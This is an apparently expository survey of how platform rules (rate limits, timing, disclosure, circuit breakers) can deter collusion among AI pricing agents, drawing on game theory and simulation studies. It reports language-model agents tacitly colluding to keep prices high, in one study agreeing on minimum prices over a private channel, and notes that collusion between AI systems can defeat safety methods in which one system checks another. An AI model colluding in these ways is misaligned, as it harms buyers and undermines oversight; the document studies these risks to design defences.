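# Mechanism design against collusion and for cooperation among AI agents: rate limits, timing, disclosure and circuit breakers

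## Collusion, cooperation and the rules a designer can set

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. An auctioneer practises it when choosing between open and sealed bids. Here the players are AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves, whether simple learning algorithms or systems built on a large language model. The designer is whoever runs the market, platform or network where the agents interact. The designer usually wants them to cooperate where that is useful, but not to collude against anyone else.

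Two shops might sell the same product on one online platform, each leaving its pricing to an agent. The platform does not write the agents' code, but it controls the conditions under which they meet. It can set a rate limit, which caps how often an agent may change its price. It can make the agents set their prices at the same moment, in turn or at random times. It can change what they earn through fees, fines or a better place in the search results. It can install a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or slows trading when a measured quantity, such as the speed of a price change, crosses a threshold. It can also decide what each agent sees of the other's prices and sales, and how soon. Economists call this last choice information design when the rest of the game stays fixed.

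Collusion here means coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of others or of the system's purpose. It is explicit if the parties communicate and agree, and tacit if they keep prices high just by watching and reacting to each other. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, and that "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on markets of language models, notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Prosecutors may therefore have no case against two agents that never exchange a message, which makes the platform's own rules more important for preventing collusion.

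Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use a wider definition of AI collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which covers cases with no market or rivalry. For example, several AI safety methods rely on one system checking or attacking another, and these methods fail if the two learn to help each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues also doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will hold for agents, whose communication can look very different from that of humans.

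### One payoff table, two readings

Cooperation is a broader idea than collusion. Each party gives up an immediate gain for a result that is better for all of them. The table below uses invented numbers to show why a designer has trouble distinguishing the two. Each cell lists agent A's payoff first, then agent B's.

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 16 |
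| **A grabs** | 16, 0 | 4, 4 |

The game can describe pricing, where holding back means keeping the price high and grabbing means undercutting. It can also describe two agents that query the same database, which becomes very slow under heavy load. In that case, holding back means rationing queries, and grabbing means flooding the database with them.

In both readings, A does better by grabbing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 16 by grabbing instead of 10, and if B grabs, A gets 4 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both grab and get 4 each, although each would get 10 if neither grabbed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both to grab, meaning this is the only combination of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

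Things change if the two meet again and again, in what game theorists call a repeated game. Suppose each agent holds back until the other grabs, and from then on grabs for ever. The grab is a deviation, a move that breaks the pattern the other player expects, and the permanent grabbing afterwards is the punishment. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A player with δ = 0.9 values 10 units next period like 9 units today. Deviating earns 6 extra units now (16 instead of 10) and costs 6 units in every later period (4 instead of 10). Holding back is worthwhile if

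$$6 \le 6\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = \frac{6\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means δ of at least 1/2.

This sum leaves out the shops' customers and the other users of the database. The incentive that sustains the cartel is numerically the same as the one that keeps the database usable. The two cases differ in their effect on outsiders. The pricing agents' extra profit comes from buyers, and *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007), a later chapter under the same title, makes harm to consumers part of the definition. The database agents gain because the service no longer jams, which also benefits outsiders. A platform rule that made the agents too impatient to sustain the high price would also make them too impatient to ration their queries.

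### How patient the sellers must be

For a market with any number of sellers, Ivaldi and colleagues derive the threshold from a deliberately bare model. There are *n* sellers with the same product and the same unit cost. If they met once, competition would push the price down to cost and profits to zero. Suppose they all charge the monopoly price instead and split the monopoly profit π equally, so that each earns π/*n* per period. The value of keeping this up for ever is

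$$\frac{\pi}{n}\,(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)}.$$

A seller that shaves its price by a hair takes the whole market for one period and earns (almost exactly) π. Then the others respond, everyone prices at cost from that point on, and the deviator earns nothing more. So the high price survives if

$$\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \pi, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

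Two sellers need a δ of at least 1/2, three need 2/3 and ten need 0.9. With δ at 0.6, two sellers can hold the monopoly price, but three have to price at cost. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to gain by undercutting. The profit π cancels out, so the size of the market makes no difference in this model.

The threshold is equivalent to a limit on the interest rate. If δ reflects only the return on money, collusion holds as long as the rate per period is below 1/(*n* − 1), which is 100 per cent for two sellers and 50 per cent for three. A period is only the time between one price change and the next, so real interest rates per period are usually far lower, and by this measure most real sellers are easily patient enough to collude. Rate limits can make collusion harder by lengthening the period.

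Ivaldi and colleagues warn that the jump from no collusion to full collusion at a single value of δ is a feature of this simple model. More generally, there are two thresholds. Sellers cannot collude below the lower one and can sustain the full monopoly outcome above the upper one. Between the two, more patient sellers (those with a higher δ) can sustain higher prices. If two firms differ in size, the smaller one, with market share *s*, needs a δ of at least 1 − *s*. A firm with a fifth of the market therefore needs a δ of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a firm with half.

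A punishment must cost the deviator more than the deviation earned, and carrying it out must be in the punishers' own interest when the time comes. A return to ordinary competition is easily credible, since every seller would price at cost anyway if it expected the others to do so. Harsher punishments are less credible. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted company's vessels. Sailing such ships loses money, so the threat is credible only if the punishers expect some long-run reward.

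The calculation also assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that everyone sees a price cut as soon as it happens. Under imperfect monitoring, players see each other's past actions only through noisy signals. For example, a seller whose sales have dropped cannot tell whether a rival has secretly offered a discount or the week was just slow. Some price cuts then go unpunished, and some price wars start even though no one had cut prices first.

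A known end date also undoes the arrangement, at least when the single round has only one equilibrium, as in the table. In the last round, everybody grabs because there are no later rounds in which to be punished. Since everybody will grab then whatever happens earlier, the threat deters nobody in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument depends on knowing which round is last, so it doesn't apply if nobody knows when the game will end.

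Together, these pieces show what each of the platform's rules affects. The frequency of moves changes δ. Disclosure rules determine whether and how soon punishment follows a deviation, and timing rules determine how long the deviator keeps its gain before anyone responds. Fees and fines change the payoffs directly. Circuit breakers are harder to classify because they are usually meant to stop a runaway process, whether or not anyone is colluding.

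### What the theory leaves open

These examples are instances of the folk theorem, which holds that if players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as it gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. In the table above, with δ at 0.9, the agents could hold back forever, take turns grabbing for an average of about 8 each, or grab in every round, which is an equilibrium at any level of patience. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over another. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory identifies an industry's possible equilibria, including collusive ones, but does not predict which will emerge.

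A designer who pushes δ below the threshold removes the collusive equilibrium from the model. If the designer raises the threshold but it stays below δ, collusion remains possible, and the theory doesn't show whether it has become rarer.

Which outcome emerges depends partly on how the agents arrive at their strategies. Much of the simulation work uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and mostly picks the highest. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, give the update rule. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, earning π and landing in situation *s*′, the program revises one entry of its table of values:

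$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets relative to the old estimate. In a pricing game, the situation is the list of prices from the last few periods, so a program can learn to respond to a rival's price cut. The program occasionally tries a random action, because otherwise it would never learn what the alternatives are worth. For a single learner in a stable environment, Q-learning reaches the best policy under fairly mild conditions. With two learners, this guarantee no longer holds, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

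The δ in the formula is again the discount factor, which here is a number the programmer sets. In the simulations of *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), raising it from 0.1 to 0.95 increased the average degree of collusion from 0.20 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is monopoly. An agent built on a language model has no such setting, so its patience has to be inferred from its behaviour. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) addresses the question that the folk theorem leaves open. In its model of firms choosing quantities, longer memory never lowers its belief-based measure of collusion and can raise it.

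### Measuring collusion

That scale is the collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the agents capture:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit the agents earn, $\pi^{N}$ is the profit in the one-shot competitive equilibrium, and $\pi^{M}$ is the monopoly profit. A value of zero means competition and a value of one means monopoly. A price above the competitive equilibrium price is called supracompetitive.

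Papers differ in how they compute the index. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses prices where the formula above uses profits, which can give a quite different result. If a product costs nothing to make and has 100 − *p* buyers at price *p*, the competitive price is 0, the monopoly price is 50 and the monopoly profit is 2,500. At a price of 25, profit is 1,875, so the index is 0.5 by price but 0.75 by profit. Figures from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers define the index the same way.

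A high index does not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues note that economists use the word for a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes the high price worth keeping, and that high prices can also come from agents that have learned badly. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms with no memory and no concern for the future, and so no way to punish anyone, restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), pairs of Q-learners averaged an index of 0.668, yet in 1,023 of 1,024 pairs at least one agent could have gained by deviating. If an agent holds a high price by mistake, a rule that makes deviation more profitable may do nothing, because the agent is already passing up a profitable deviation.

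### Telling collusion from cooperation

Asking who bears the cost is the right test, but it can be hard to apply. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls this the boundary problem. Part of the problem is statistical, because agents with the same training data or similar architecture will often act alike without coordinating, and an overseer who sees only matching behaviour may be unable to tell whether they coordinated. Another part is the lack of a baseline. In a simulated market, the researcher wrote the demand function and can calculate the competitive price, but on a live platform someone has to estimate it. For a new kind of agent network, there may be no accepted idea of what competitive behaviour would look like.

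Rules that are too loose allow collusion, and rules that are too strict block useful cooperation. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing every form of coordination can make agents too cautious to cooperate on legitimate tasks, and that limits on communication hinder shared work as well as cartels. They conclude that no single architecture prevents collusion everywhere, since a design that suits a marketplace could do harm among cooperating robots. A platform that hosts only competing sellers can use blunt rules, but one whose agents compete on price and also share a delivery network can do so only if it can apply different rules to each activity.

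### Where the research agenda comes from

These rules were only recently grouped into one field of study. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, asks for mechanism design that promotes cooperation or prevents collusion among agents built on frontier models, and for information design ("what to reveal to which agents"). It also lists ways to stabilise volatile networks: circuit breakers, synchronisation or desynchronisation, and limits on how often agents act.

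Much the same list appears in the report by Hammond and colleagues, but the foundation published that too, as its first technical report, so the two are not independent support for the agenda. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion. Fixing the first two requires more cooperation, while fixing collusion requires less. They suggest that regulation could require pauses in safety-critical systems when behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, they also suggest controls on whether models update at the same time, limits on the size and frequency of learning updates, and limits on the number of agents that interact, possibly through something like congestion pricing. A cap on learning updates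 does not limit how often an agent acts, since it may reprice every second with a strategy that has not changed for a month. Hammond and colleagues found in early 2025 that few researchers had proposed remedies for collusion, and that those who had were working on a narrow range of purely economic settings.

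## How AI agents come to collude without being told to

Pricing agents can reach high prices in at least four ways without being told to collude. Some learn to punish a rival's price cuts. Others arrive at high prices together because their estimates share the same errors, or because they learn from their own sales as if they had no rivals. Agents built on language models often start high and stop cutting, apparently without learning by trial and error. A platform has to distinguish these cases because a rule that works on one may not work on another. Delaying the news of a price cut, for example, weakens the threat of retaliation but has no effect on agents that never retaliate.

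Most of the experiments use the same simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues used for their pricing programs. In the two-seller version, each seller has a unit cost of 1 and both set their prices at the same moment in every period. Seller *i* then sells to a share of the buyers equal to

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1},$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who buy nothing. A cheaper seller gains customers but never takes all of them. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The table gives the profits that follow from the formula if each seller picks one of these two prices, with A's profit first.

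| | B charges 1.92 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.92** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **A charges 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with undercutting in the place of grabbing.

### Learned reward and punishment

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs set prices in this market. Each program could base its price on what both sellers had charged in the previous period, and each explored less over time. The programs exchanged no messages. Prices settled above the competitive level, even when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

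To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to undercut its rival, and then let it choose freely again. The rival cut its own price in response, and then both prices climbed back to the old level. A cartel that punishes cheating and then forgives it would produce the same pattern, so the researchers concluded that the programs had learned to reward and punish.

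Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners with learning switched off. In 914 of them, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point, and so after any disturbance. A forced price rise set off the same apparent retaliation as a forced cut. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that Epivent and Lambin also found that the standard Q-learning program punishes price rises. A cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more, so the return to high prices after a forced cut does not prove that the programs deter cheating.

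Other algorithms do sometimes learn punishments that deter price cuts. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied soft actor-critic programs, which choose from a continuous range of prices and maximise their average profit. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Rules that weaken punishment would therefore have a deterrent to act on in some of these markets, but not in most.

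Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning is too slow to matter in practice. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also calls real-time Q-learning impractical in actual markets. In Calvano and colleagues' set-up, a run counts as settled only after the programs' preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which is more than eleven years at one price an hour. Frick's programs can converge within 50,000 periods, which is almost six years at one price an hour but only about five weeks at one a minute. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how often sellers can change their prices, which a rate limit would restrict.

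Sellers can also train a program in a simulation or write the strategy themselves, instead of having the program learn in the live market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* describes a rule that rewards mutual high prices and punishes a deviation for one period, which a programmer could write in a few lines of code.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) argue in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion learned in training fails outside the training environment. An experiment by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, is consistent with this. They trained Q-learners against each other until their strategies settled, then paired a trained program with a language-model agent. In 20 runs of 1,000 periods, the two never settled on a common price. The lower of the two final prices averaged 2 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learner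 had stopped learning, and 8 per cent when it was still learning. A program that colludes well with its training partner may therefore be harmless when paired with an unfamiliar program, unless both run the same software.

### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how programs can keep prices high without remembering what their rivals did, and so without punishing them. These programs are simpler Q-learners, which hold one estimate for each price and update only the estimate for the price they just charged. The profits in the table above can illustrate the cycle for two such programs that care only about current profit.

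1. Both charge 1.92, and each estimates that this price is worth 0.34.
2. A occasionally tries 1.47 while B is still charging 1.92. This earns A 0.37, so its estimate for the low price rises above 0.34 and A switches to it.
3. B now earns only 0.12 at the high price and soon switches too. With both at 1.47, each earns 0.22, and both programs' estimates for the low price fall.
4. Neither program charges 1.92 much during this time, so the estimates for the high price stay close to their old value. Once the estimates for the low price have dropped below them, both programs return to 1.92 at nearly the same time.

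Each program compares the two prices wrongly because its estimate for the high price comes from periods when the rival also charged the high price, while its estimate for the low price comes from periods when both charged the low price. It never compares the two prices against the same behaviour by the rival, so it doesn't detect that the low price would earn more whichever price the rival charged. If only one program went back to the high price of 1.92, it would earn 0.12 and soon stop charging that price. The two programs manage to return to 1.92 because their estimates fall together, even though each explores independently.

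The result is imperfect collusion, in which the programs charge high prices most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the same mechanism can produce the high prices that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in simulations. In a model of online keyword auctions, the mechanism can also lead advertisers' programs to split the keywords between them.

The cycle depends on outdated estimates for rarely used prices. It disappears if a program updates all its estimates at the same speed, for instance because it learns what the prices it did not choose would have earned. A platform could therefore break spontaneous coupling by giving agents more information, whereas it would give them less to hide price cuts from would-be punishers. The programs must also switch at nearly the same time, so random update times might matter even without punishment.

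Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration. This explanation fits spontaneous coupling well. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning with enough random exploration did not collude. Banchio and Mantegazza accept that the programs are making a mistake, but use a model to explain why the programs correct it only briefly before making it again. Buyers pay the high price whether it comes from collusion or error, and a seller has little reason to fix an error that raises its profit.

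### Learning as if there were no rivals

Banchio and Mantegazza also point out that simple Q-learning is wrongly specified for any game, because it treats the value of a price as depending only on the program's own choice. The same error can raise prices in a different way if sellers experiment at the same time.

Suppose sellers A and B both charge 1.47 and each earn 0.22. If A alone tests 1.92, its profit drops to 0.12 and it learns to avoid that price. If B happens to test 1.92 in the same period, A's profit rises to 0.34. A pricing program that ignores B's price will then estimate that charging more loses few customers, even though few left only because B had raised its price too.

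Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found this kind of coordination among sellers using the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which favours options that look profitable or that it has tried too rarely to judge. Banchio and Mantegazza explain that the high prices in that study came from sellers experimenting at the same time. In spontaneous coupling, the experiments are independent, and outdated estimates link the programs. A rule against retaliation would prevent neither, but making sellers experiment at different times would directly correct the faulty inference drawn from simultaneous experiments.

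A more basic doubt is how far these findings apply to real sellers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing. The objection that collusion takes too long to learn is weaker for agents built on language models, because they need no training in the market before they start.

### Language-model agents

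Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) produced the first result of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes their main experiment, in which they placed GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market for 300 periods and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, but each saw recent market data and short notes it had written to itself. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

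The wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes two versions of the prompt, neither of which told the agents to collude. One told them to avoid actions that would undermine profitability, while the other mentioned exploration and said that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. The agents often wrote in their notes that they were concerned about price wars, although a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

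More recent experiments find similar behaviour in other models. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, found tacit collusion in a small open model with 7 billion parameters, even when it led the agents to expect prices near the competitive level. Adding noise did not reduce the collusion and may have made it worse. Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of several goods to sell.

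Keppo and colleagues tested how easily such collusion breaks down. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods. They set patience in the prompt by giving each agent a discount factor. Two patient agents settled at a price of 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price, while two agents told to care only about current profit settled at 1.47.

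Keppo and colleagues then increased the number of patient sellers and reported prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they measured every price against the competitive price for two sellers, which understates the markup because the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table below gives benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula, along with the collusion index if every seller charges the average price.

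| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.36 |

The direction of their finding holds with three or more sellers, but the size of the effect changes a good deal. Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly, perhaps partly because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but the lowest of their final prices, shown in the table, was still 15 per cent above the competitive level.

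Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of selling agents that differed from each other. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the average price from 1.80 to 1.62. When only one of the two could see its rival's past prices, the average fell to 1.58. Replacing one of the 32-billion-parameter models with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the price, but the pair took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. The larger model held a steady high price early on, and the smaller one gradually followed.

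When they repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, differences between the agents helped buyers a little by lowering prices, but also brought the sellers closer to monopoly profit. They nevertheless concluded that differences weaken collusion there too. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92, and lost so many buyers that the collusion index was only about 0.14. The average price was 2.09 with unequal access to data and 2.00 with unequal patience, which raised the index to about 0.83 and 0.96 respectively. An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect, lowering the price two patient agents charged to 1.04, barely above cost.

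**Mixed vendors.** *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning kept to a minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The experiment covered eleven combinations of models, eight of which are in the table. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and results were measured over the last 50 periods of each run. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50 periods.

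| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

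GPT's index is negative because its prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that profits collapsed, not because its sellers competed. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit.

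Mixing vendors did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini and Claude earned higher profits together than either did alone, while profits in the market with one of each of the four models were close to competitive levels. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets is statistically significant on the paper's main test, but the result for the four-model market remains significant on a second test.

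Punishment seems to have played only a small part in keeping these prices high. In the first period, Gemini agents charged 3.00 and Claude agents 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Their prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly levelled off. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time and Claude agents 18 per cent. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this. In markets shared with Gemini, they charged 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85 and had a collusion index of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. Slowing down retaliation would change little in such a market, because Gemini and Claude agents rarely retaliate.

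*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that algorithms collude only if their designers choose matching settings, which would make the designers the real colluders. Gemini and Claude nearly reached monopoly profit together even though they come from different companies. But the experimenter gave them the same prompt and form of memory, so the market was less diverse than one in which each seller writes its own instructions.

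**Private messages.** Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game with three to eight agents, each seeking its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes both as collusion. The agreement on minimum prices clearly is, but the price matching is hard to judge, because identical sellers in perfect competition would also match prices to the penny and Anthropic published no price levels for this game.

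In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for a code branch. This tendency to make the same choice could help explain how sellers reach a common price without an agreement, and it resembles the identical opening prices of the Gemini and Claude agents.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations that began to use pricing software. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, margins rose in local markets with two stations only after both had adopted the software.

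This makes it less likely that the software raised margins merely by helping each station estimate its own demand better, since a station that adopted it alone should then have gained too. It does not show how the two programs kept margins high. Learned punishment, spontaneous coupling and coinciding experiments would each fit the pattern, because all three require at least two algorithms. Software deliberately written to follow the other station's price would fit it too. Distinguishing these explanations would require access to the programs, or a way to disturb one station's price and watch the other's response. There is no market evidence of this kind for language-model agents. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such agents were too new in pricing to have produced large-scale public data.

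## Limits on how often agents may act

Limiting how often agents change their prices can make collusion harder to sustain, because a longer interval delays any price war and so lowers the discount factor. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, describe it as well known that frequent pricing makes collusion easier to sustain if firms see each other's prices exactly. When firms see only noisy signals, however, a longer interval can make collusion easier.

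### From the interval to the discount factor

Suppose every seller sets its price at the same fixed times, Δ years apart (Δ now means an interval, not the collusion index), and the interest rate is *r* a year. The weight on the next period's profit is then

$$\delta = e^{-r\Delta}.$$

Take *n* identical sellers who share a monopoly profit of π a year. If they collude for ever, each one's share is worth π/(*nr*). A seller that undercuts takes the whole market until the next pricing time, which is worth π(1 − e^(−rΔ))/*r*, and earns nothing after that. Collusion therefore holds if

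$$\frac{1}{n} \ge 1 - e^{-r\Delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

This is the familiar threshold δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, expressed in calendar time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a platform would have to freeze prices for more than 13.9 years at a time to prevent two sellers from colluding. Ten sellers could hold the monopoly price at any interval up to about two years. With one price change a day, δ is 0.99986 and up to about 7,300 sellers can still collude.

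In the model, collusion becomes impossible at the threshold of 7,300 sellers, but this doesn't mean that groups just below it are likely to collude. The calculation does show that if interest is the only reason to discount the future, no rate limit that a working market could tolerate will make two sellers too impatient to collude.

The arrangement may also simply end. If it breaks down at an average rate of λ times a year, at unpredictable moments, the discount factor becomes

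$$\delta = e^{-(r+\lambda)\Delta}.$$

If one of two sellers replaces its agent once a week on average, and the new agent knows nothing of the old understanding, the longest interval that permits collusion falls from 14 years to 4.8 days. Without interest, this limit would be only a few minutes longer. If each seller independently replaces its agent once a week on average, breakdowns come twice as often and the limit is 2.4 days. The table gives the largest number of sellers that can hold the monopoly price under each assumption.

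| Interval between price changes | Interest of 5% a year only | With a breakdown once a week on average |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | about 10.5 million | about 10,000 |
| One hour | about 175,000 | 168 |
| One day | about 7,300 | 7 |
| One week | about 1,040 | none |

So the argument applies where agents come and go quickly compared with the interval between their moves. Limiting agents to one price change a week would be tolerable in some markets, and it is enough to remove the collusive equilibrium if agents also turn over weekly. But the turnover must end the collusion, and a new agent that reads the price history can continue it. A copy of the same model with the same prompt may not need the history, since Gemini and Claude agents opened at the same high prices in every run of *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

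The formula also assumes that an agent discounts future profit according to how much time passes. A Q-learning program with δ fixed at 0.95 per move keeps that value whether its moves are a minute or a month apart, unless its owner changes the setting. The same is true of a language-model agent whose prompt states a discount factor per period. The programs that Frick studied do not discount future profit at all, so lengthening the interval between moves would not make them give it less weight.

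The argument also does not apply to high prices that don't depend on punishment, such as those from spontaneous coupling. In Frick's simulations without effective punishments, the profitable deviations that the programs overlooked were typically worth only hundredths of a per cent. A longer interval would raise the gain from a deviation and the ordinary profit per period in the same proportion, so the temptation to deviate would remain about as small.

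Rate limits may be more useful for preventing programs from learning to collude. Frick's programs can learn to do so in 50,000 periods, which would take 137 years at one price change a day. A daily limit would in practice stop such a program from learning to collude in the live market, whatever its discount factor. It would not stop language models or programs trained in a simulation from colluding.

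### Minimum intervals and average caps

A cap on the average number of actions can allow bursts that a minimum interval would prevent, even if both allow one action a day in the long run. Engineers often enforce an average cap with a token bucket algorithm. Each agent has a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate ρ until it is full. Every action uses one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. Over any stretch of time *T*, an agent can therefore act at most *b* + ρ*T* times, but if its bucket starts full, it can take the first *b* of those actions in a burst.

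Suppose each seller's bucket holds ten tokens and gains one a day. Sellers that collude at a steady price make no price changes, so their buckets are full after ten days. If seller A then undercuts, seller B can cut its own price a minute later and still have nine tokens left. Going back to the high price after the price war uses one more token.

The calculation above depends on how long the undercutter keeps its gain, which here is one minute rather than one day. The table's last column shows about 10,000 sellers for one minute and seven for one day. The cap barely delays punishment because colluding sellers still have their full allowance when one of them undercuts.

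A minimum interval can have the same gap, depending on how the platform counts it. If each seller only has to wait a day between its own price changes, a seller that has held its price for a month can respond to a cut at once. The undercutter has just changed its price, so it must wait a day before it can react. Undercutting is therefore less attractive under this rule than with no limit at all.

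To delay punishment, the platform has to either let everyone's changes take effect only at the same fixed times, as the formula assumes, or hold back every change for a set time and hide it from rivals until then. Both rules also slow honest reactions to a change in cost and responses to an agent that breaks a useful understanding, such as one to ration database queries.

Average caps restrict behaviour that takes many moves in quick succession, such as testing a long list of prices to see how a rival responds, or fighting a price war in small steps. But a single sharp price cut, which is the simplest and harshest punishment, needs only one token, so the cap has little effect on it.

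### Sellers that move at different speeds

So far every seller has faced the same limit, but online shops often differ widely in how often they change prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that such differences can raise prices without collusion. They collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. The figures below come from the paper's October 2021 draft, which identifies the retailers only as A to E.

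Retailers A and B changed prices at all hours, C once a day in the early morning, and D and E once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. The slower retailers were more expensive. For identical products, B charged about 7 per cent more than A, C about 10 per cent, D 28 per cent and E 33 per cent.

The fast retailers also appeared to react to the slow ones. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but did not. In the three days after D changed a price, A changed its own price for the same product 13 per cent more often than usual, and B did so 34 per cent more often. The extra changes came only after D changed its price, which makes it less likely that all three were responding to the same news about demand or costs.

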